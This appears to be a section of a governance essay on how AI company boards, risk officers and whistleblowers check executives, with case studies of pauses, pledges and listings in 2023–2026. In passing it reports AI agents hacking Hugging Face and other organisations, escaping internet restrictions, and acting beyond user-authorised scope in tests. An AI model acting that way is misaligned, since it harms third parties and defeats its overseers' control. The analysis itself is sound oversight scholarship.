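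A rule on overrides would have put that disagreement in front of them. For the January launch in the worked example, the record might read: "The chief executive overrides the risk officer, who rates the risk of theft as high and advises waiting until March. He says that customers have signed contracts and that he expects the new access controls to work. She replies that nobody has tested the controls. The override ends on 31 March." The committee should receive this record before the launch.

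After a few years, the directors can also use the record to count how often the overruled person turned out to be right. Executives may respond by settling disagreements in conversation, so that they never formally override anyone. The risk officer should therefore be able to enter her own view in it without waiting for an override.

Direct evidence that override records prevent disasters is hard to find. In *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance*, Baugh, Ege and Yust found that banks which disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls between 2005 and 2017 later took more risk and performed worse. This finding supports careful controls in general but provides little evidence about override records. Anthropic's policy comes close to requiring such a record, but the board ordinarily sees the internal feedback only after the decision.

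### Staff reports and security from dismissal

The person who knows a safeguard is failing is often an engineer with no part in the launch decision. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it would release former staff from them. Later that year it published a policy on raising concerns.

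Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them take complaints about that officer to the board. The company committed not to use agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

California's SB 53 turned some of this into law. Large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The law's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who finds a shared password might fall outside it, though the state's general whistleblower law may protect her. A company can extend the same protection to everyone.

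Aviation has the most encouraging record on staff reporting. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and others report mistakes, including their own. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the aviation regulator, which could ground them. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. The system has received well over a million reports. Flying has become much safer over the same period for many reasons, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed, but they show that people will report if they trust whoever receives the report. An AI company's channel should therefore lead to the risk officer or the board committee and bypass the reporter's own manager.

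Reporting a colleague's misconduct is more dangerous than reporting one's own mistake. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied frauds at large American companies. Of the employees publicly named as having exposed one, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

Senior risk staff are no better protected. Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS until 2004. In 2009, after the bank's rescue, he told Parliament that he had lost his job for warning that its sales were growing too fast for its controls. HBOS denied this, and a review it commissioned from the accountants KPMG didn't support his account. Nobody disputes that his replacement was a sales manager with no background in risk management. If a board committee had needed to consent to both the dismissal and the replacement,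 it might still have agreed to dismiss Moore, but it would have had to explain why it accepted his successor.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, want stronger guarantees for outside overseers, including funding that the company can't withdraw and fixed, staggered terms with removal only for cause. They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees serve one-year terms. Yoshino and Lemos sit on the board that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, so they are recommending their own arrangement. They report that the board has made more than 200 decisions and that its rulings on whether posts stay up bind Meta. This is decent evidence that a large company will obey overseers it can't dismiss. But restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, while a three-month delay to its best model might cost billions.

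A fixed term of perhaps five years would help protect a risk officer, as would regular meetings with the committee with no executives present. Her contract should also let her keep her unvested shares and give her a year's pay if the company dismisses her without cause. The executives could still dismiss her, but she could afford to take that risk when challenging them.

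## What AI companies did when safety limits cost money

A fixed term and a good contract might help a risk officer stand up to executives, but it is hard to find a public example of one doing so at an AI company. In about ten public episodes between November 2023 and December 2026, safety conflicted, or seemed to conflict, with making money. A director would want to know what limit applied in each case, what it cost to keep, who decided, and whether the board or a risk officer changed the outcome.

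### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had no published risk limit to cite when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The company issued its first Preparedness Framework, which set capability thresholds, a month later.

The OpenAI board's decision to remove Altman put a lot of money at risk. Time reported that the company was worth more than $80 billion, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The decision held for only about five days before Altman returned.

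The review that Stokel-Walker cites attributed the episode to a breakdown in trust, and the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes, so this was not strictly a case of commercial pressure overriding a safety limit. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a podcast interview that May that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. If she is right, the breakdown in trust was also a safety problem, because directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them about safeguards can't rely on the risk ratings he sends them.

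The framework of December 2023 gave the new board a more modest power, to reverse executives' decisions about releases. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, concluded more broadly, in a passage quoted by Time, that without outside oversight self-regulation "will end up unenforceable", especially when the profits at stake are immense. They are not neutral, having just lost a fight with Altman, but they had tried harder than most people to make self-regulation work.

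### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It isn't publicly known to have stopped for that reason, so the cost of keeping the promise is unknown. Anthropic removed the promise in version 3 of its policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

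Anthropic's main reason was its worry about leaving careless rivals in the lead. Its chief executive has since written, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies soon take more interest in those practices. He concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

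There may also have been a practical reason. The leader of the policy rewrite has claimed that the strongest grade of security cannot currently be achieved. If that is true, a firm pledge could eventually have forced Anthropic to stop, however hard it worked.

Critics see a simpler, financial motive. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post, points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the same month, and describes the policy as loosening step by step as the company's value rose. It also notes that SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, when the second version of the policy replaced some measurable thresholds with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. The lower scores are decent evidence that the policy had become less precise. The valuations are much weaker evidence about motive, because Anthropic's value was climbing steeply throughout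 the period and a stricter policy would also have coincided with a higher valuation.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust probably agreed to the change. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the directors to consult the Trust before approving any revision. A search found no account of what either body said, so one of them may have resisted an even looser draft, or nobody may have objected.

Whatever the motive, the change made it harder for a director to challenge the executives. In January 2026, a director who thought the safeguards were inadequate could have quoted the company's own promise. By March, she would have had to show that a pause would do more good than harm given the company's many rivals, and the executives know far more about those rivals than she does.

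In the same month, Anthropic kept a different limit and lost a very large customer as a result. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, effectively blacklisting it, after Amodei refused to remove safeguards from its model. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's decisions. The abandoned pledge could have stopped Anthropic from building its next model, which would have cost far more than losing one customer, so we can't infer from the refusal whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge under pressure.

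### The pauses of 2026

The companies announced more restraint in the second half of 2026 than in all the years before. The table lists what each held back.

| Month | What the company held back | For how long | What had happened before | Who visibly changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | Nobody named |
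| August | Anthropic: outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | It had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations | Nobody named |
| By mid-September | Meta: the launch of a Muse model | Not found | It had disclosed that a Muse model hacked another company during a test | Nobody named |
| September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No end date found | An agent had got round its internet restrictions on 20 September | Nobody named |
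| September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date found | The model had done badly in internal safety tests | Researchers who raised concerns |
| November | Anthropic: training of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Amodei, who announced it |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Both pauses followed incidents that were already public. Anthropic had found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and it announced them nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Neither company had published a limit in advance, such as a required two-week pause after an incident of this kind, and executives chose both the pause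 and its length after the event.

OpenAI's August pause was also short. The company began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run. The pause could still have been useful, since two weeks is long enough to fix a known hole in a test environment. But it probably delayed revenue only slightly, and OpenAI has not published a figure.

OpenAI's September pause covered more work. OpenAI's report attributed it to the agent that escaped its restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connected it with incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but nobody outside the company can tell when that condition has been met or whose confidence counts.

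OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing The Wall Street Journal. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. If so, staff with no formal veto persuaded executives to give up a planned release. The timing was expensive, because Astra would have competed with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had launched on 22 September and Zvi thought was clearly the best model available.

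A model that ignores its instructions is also a bad product. A business customer whose AI agent broke into a supplier's network would want a refund and might sue. Safety and commercial interest therefore both favored the decision, at least in part, which makes it a weaker test of the company's resolve than it first appears. A better test would be a decision about a model that customers love and that behaves perfectly for them, but would also help someone make a pathogen.

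The least is known about Meta. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned the delay on 15 September while suggesting that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. The example supported his argument, which is a reason to want more detail about it. He also controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so a director who wanted a longer delay could not have used a shareholder vote to overrule him.

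On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him blaming the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI had reported these itself. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

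The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 occasions, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The state is also seeking court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could do the company more harm. The OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company, is also a defendant, so it now has its own legal interest in how people judge the tests.

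Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI also announced that researchers from METR and Apollo Research would come in to evaluate its models. It had promised something similar in September, so the lawsuit didn't cause the evaluations, though it may have affected when OpenAI announced them.

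### Anthropic's stock listing

A listing gives executives a new reason to resist delays, because thousands of investors now see immediately what a delay costs. In June 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reported that Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, and that investors had asked for several times as many shares as were on offer. Any discount was therefore too small to see. Buyers may have admired the mission or doubted that it would ever cost them much.

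Anthropic's prospectus tells investors that the directors must weigh other interests against those of shareholders, so a shareholder can't claim to be surprised if the company delays a model. But it doesn't require the directors to delay one. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that the mechanisms leave Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Anthropic's general counsel made much the same point in 2024, when he told Time that the company's legal form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

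Zvi reads the prospectus more harshly. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A defender could answer that lawyers write prospectuses to avoid promises that shareholders might later sue over, so even a company that fully intended to slow down would publish something guarded. That seems a fair answer on tone, but it is less convincing on pacing, where the chief executive's position matched the prospectus.

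Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. His September essay matches Zvi's reading of the prospectus. The essay commits Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but leaves limits on pace to coordination among companies. Some of that coordination would need the government's help to be legal. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit designed not to put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors is easier to keep, but its board can't enforce the limit until those competitors agree.

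The companies may not agree soon, partly because they can't see one another's work. When asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, Altman said he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. TheWrap quotes him as blaming "the race dynamic in the fog of war". Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, believes reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination, but he also writes that developers can do a lot alone, including slowing down where necessary.

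On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic slowed down alone, postponing the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before such training begins. It also moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and reported fixing over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

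Six weeks is a substantial delay by the industry's standards. Amodei notes that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so Anthropic may have given up a large part of any lead it had. A rough estimate of the revenue is possible too. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion, The Business Times reports. Suppose that this growth continues, that all of it depends on new models, and that the delay pushes all of it back by six weeks, or 1.4 months. Annualised revenue would then run

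1.4 × $10 billion = $14 billion

below its previous path, and the company would lose about $14 billion over a year. That is around 6% of the cash it held after the share sale. The true cost is probably lower, because customers will go on buying more of the existing models in the meantime.

Amodei's 1.3% stake in Anthropic was worth $19.8 billion at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), so a 10% fall in the share price would cost him about $2 billion. He has said that he and his co-founders will give away 80% of their wealth, which should weaken his financial incentive but not remove it.

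The delay is the best evidence so far that a listed AI company can put safety ahead of short-term revenue, but nobody has published the date of the decision. If Anthropic decided before the listing, the people who bought shares on 19 November didn't know about it. If it decided afterwards, it settled a very large question in a week and a half. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them next year without breaking its word.

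Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes some of the new measures and doubts others. He argues that the companies have not given the embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because the companies also have trade secrets to protect. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would find this out or why it would then act on it. A board could partly answer this by writing down, before January, which results would postpone the training again.

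Amodei wants a law under which regulators could block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk, so that people don't have to rely on such promises for long. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Zvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion after their defeat at OpenAI.

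### OpenAI stays private for now

By contrast, OpenAI's Sam Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 in an interview with Fortune published on 12 September. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, quote him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of the safety work ahead. According to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*, he later told reporters that Wall Street's short-term expectations could clash with slowdowns for safety, though he thought waiting too long would also do harm.

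Safety may not have been the only reason OpenAI delayed its IPO. In *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs*, Taube cites a finance professor who blames volatile markets and high interest rates for the autumn's delayed listings in general. Anthropic's success in November suggests that OpenAI could have found buyers, but Altman couldn't have been sure of this in September.

The postponement is also temporary. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports that OpenAI has filed to go public and is considering a listing next year. A search found no public prospectus, so investors can't yet read how OpenAI would describe its safety committee's power to stop a release. That description will be worth comparing with the agreement with California, since a power that costs shareholders money belongs among the prospectus's risk factors.

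In Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman imagines apologising to investors for a decision "extremely against your financial interest" and making it anyway for the good of humanity. Staying private does not free OpenAI from investors, because it has private ones too, and they were among the people who pressed for Altman's return in 2023.

### Reading the cases together

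In every case of restraint in 2026, the chief executive either announced the decision or is not known to have opposed it. These cases therefore show executives limiting themselves, and none shows a director or risk officer holding an executive to a limit he wanted to break. The one public case of a board openly fighting its chief executive was in 2023. The directors lost, but they weren't enforcing a risk limit. A clear test would require a board to enforce a risk limit against its chief executive's opposition, and that hasn't happened.

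OpenAI's safety committee formally requested a delay twice, according to its chair's testimony. These requests come closest to an example of a board committee enforcing a safety limit that cost money. If the executives wanted to go ahead both times, the committee did exactly what a board committee should. But the executives may have agreed at once, or the requests may have concerned minor releases.

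Self-restraint protects the public, but only while executives favor it. Within a year, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, said it would limit its pace only with others, and then delayed a model by itself. Amodei has a reasonable explanation for the last change, which is that the events of the summer alarmed him. Next year's events could persuade him against restraint, and nothing in the company's public documents would then require the board to object.

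Publicity also distorts the sample. Most of the pauses followed incidents that the public already knew about, when doing nothing would have looked terrible. Some of the incidents came out only because outsiders asked. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to KTVU. The public also learned from the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved.

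The lack of recorded vetoes doesn't show that boards never matter. Even a perfect board might never veto a launch, because executives who expected a refusal wouldn't propose it. A risk officer who privately talks an executive out of a launch leaves no record, and the executive may take the credit. When an overseer gives way, that also stays hidden unless somebody leaks it. The emails from two OpenAI employees who warned executives about security became public only months later.

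The silence has become slightly more informative since November, because OpenAI is now defending itself in court against the charge that it put growth before safety. If its safety committee had overruled the executives in August or September, its lawyers would have a strong reason to say so. They may still do so, since the case is only weeks old. If the case proceeds, California can also demand the minutes and emails behind each pause, which would give outsiders their first chance to see who wanted to stop and who had to be persuaded.
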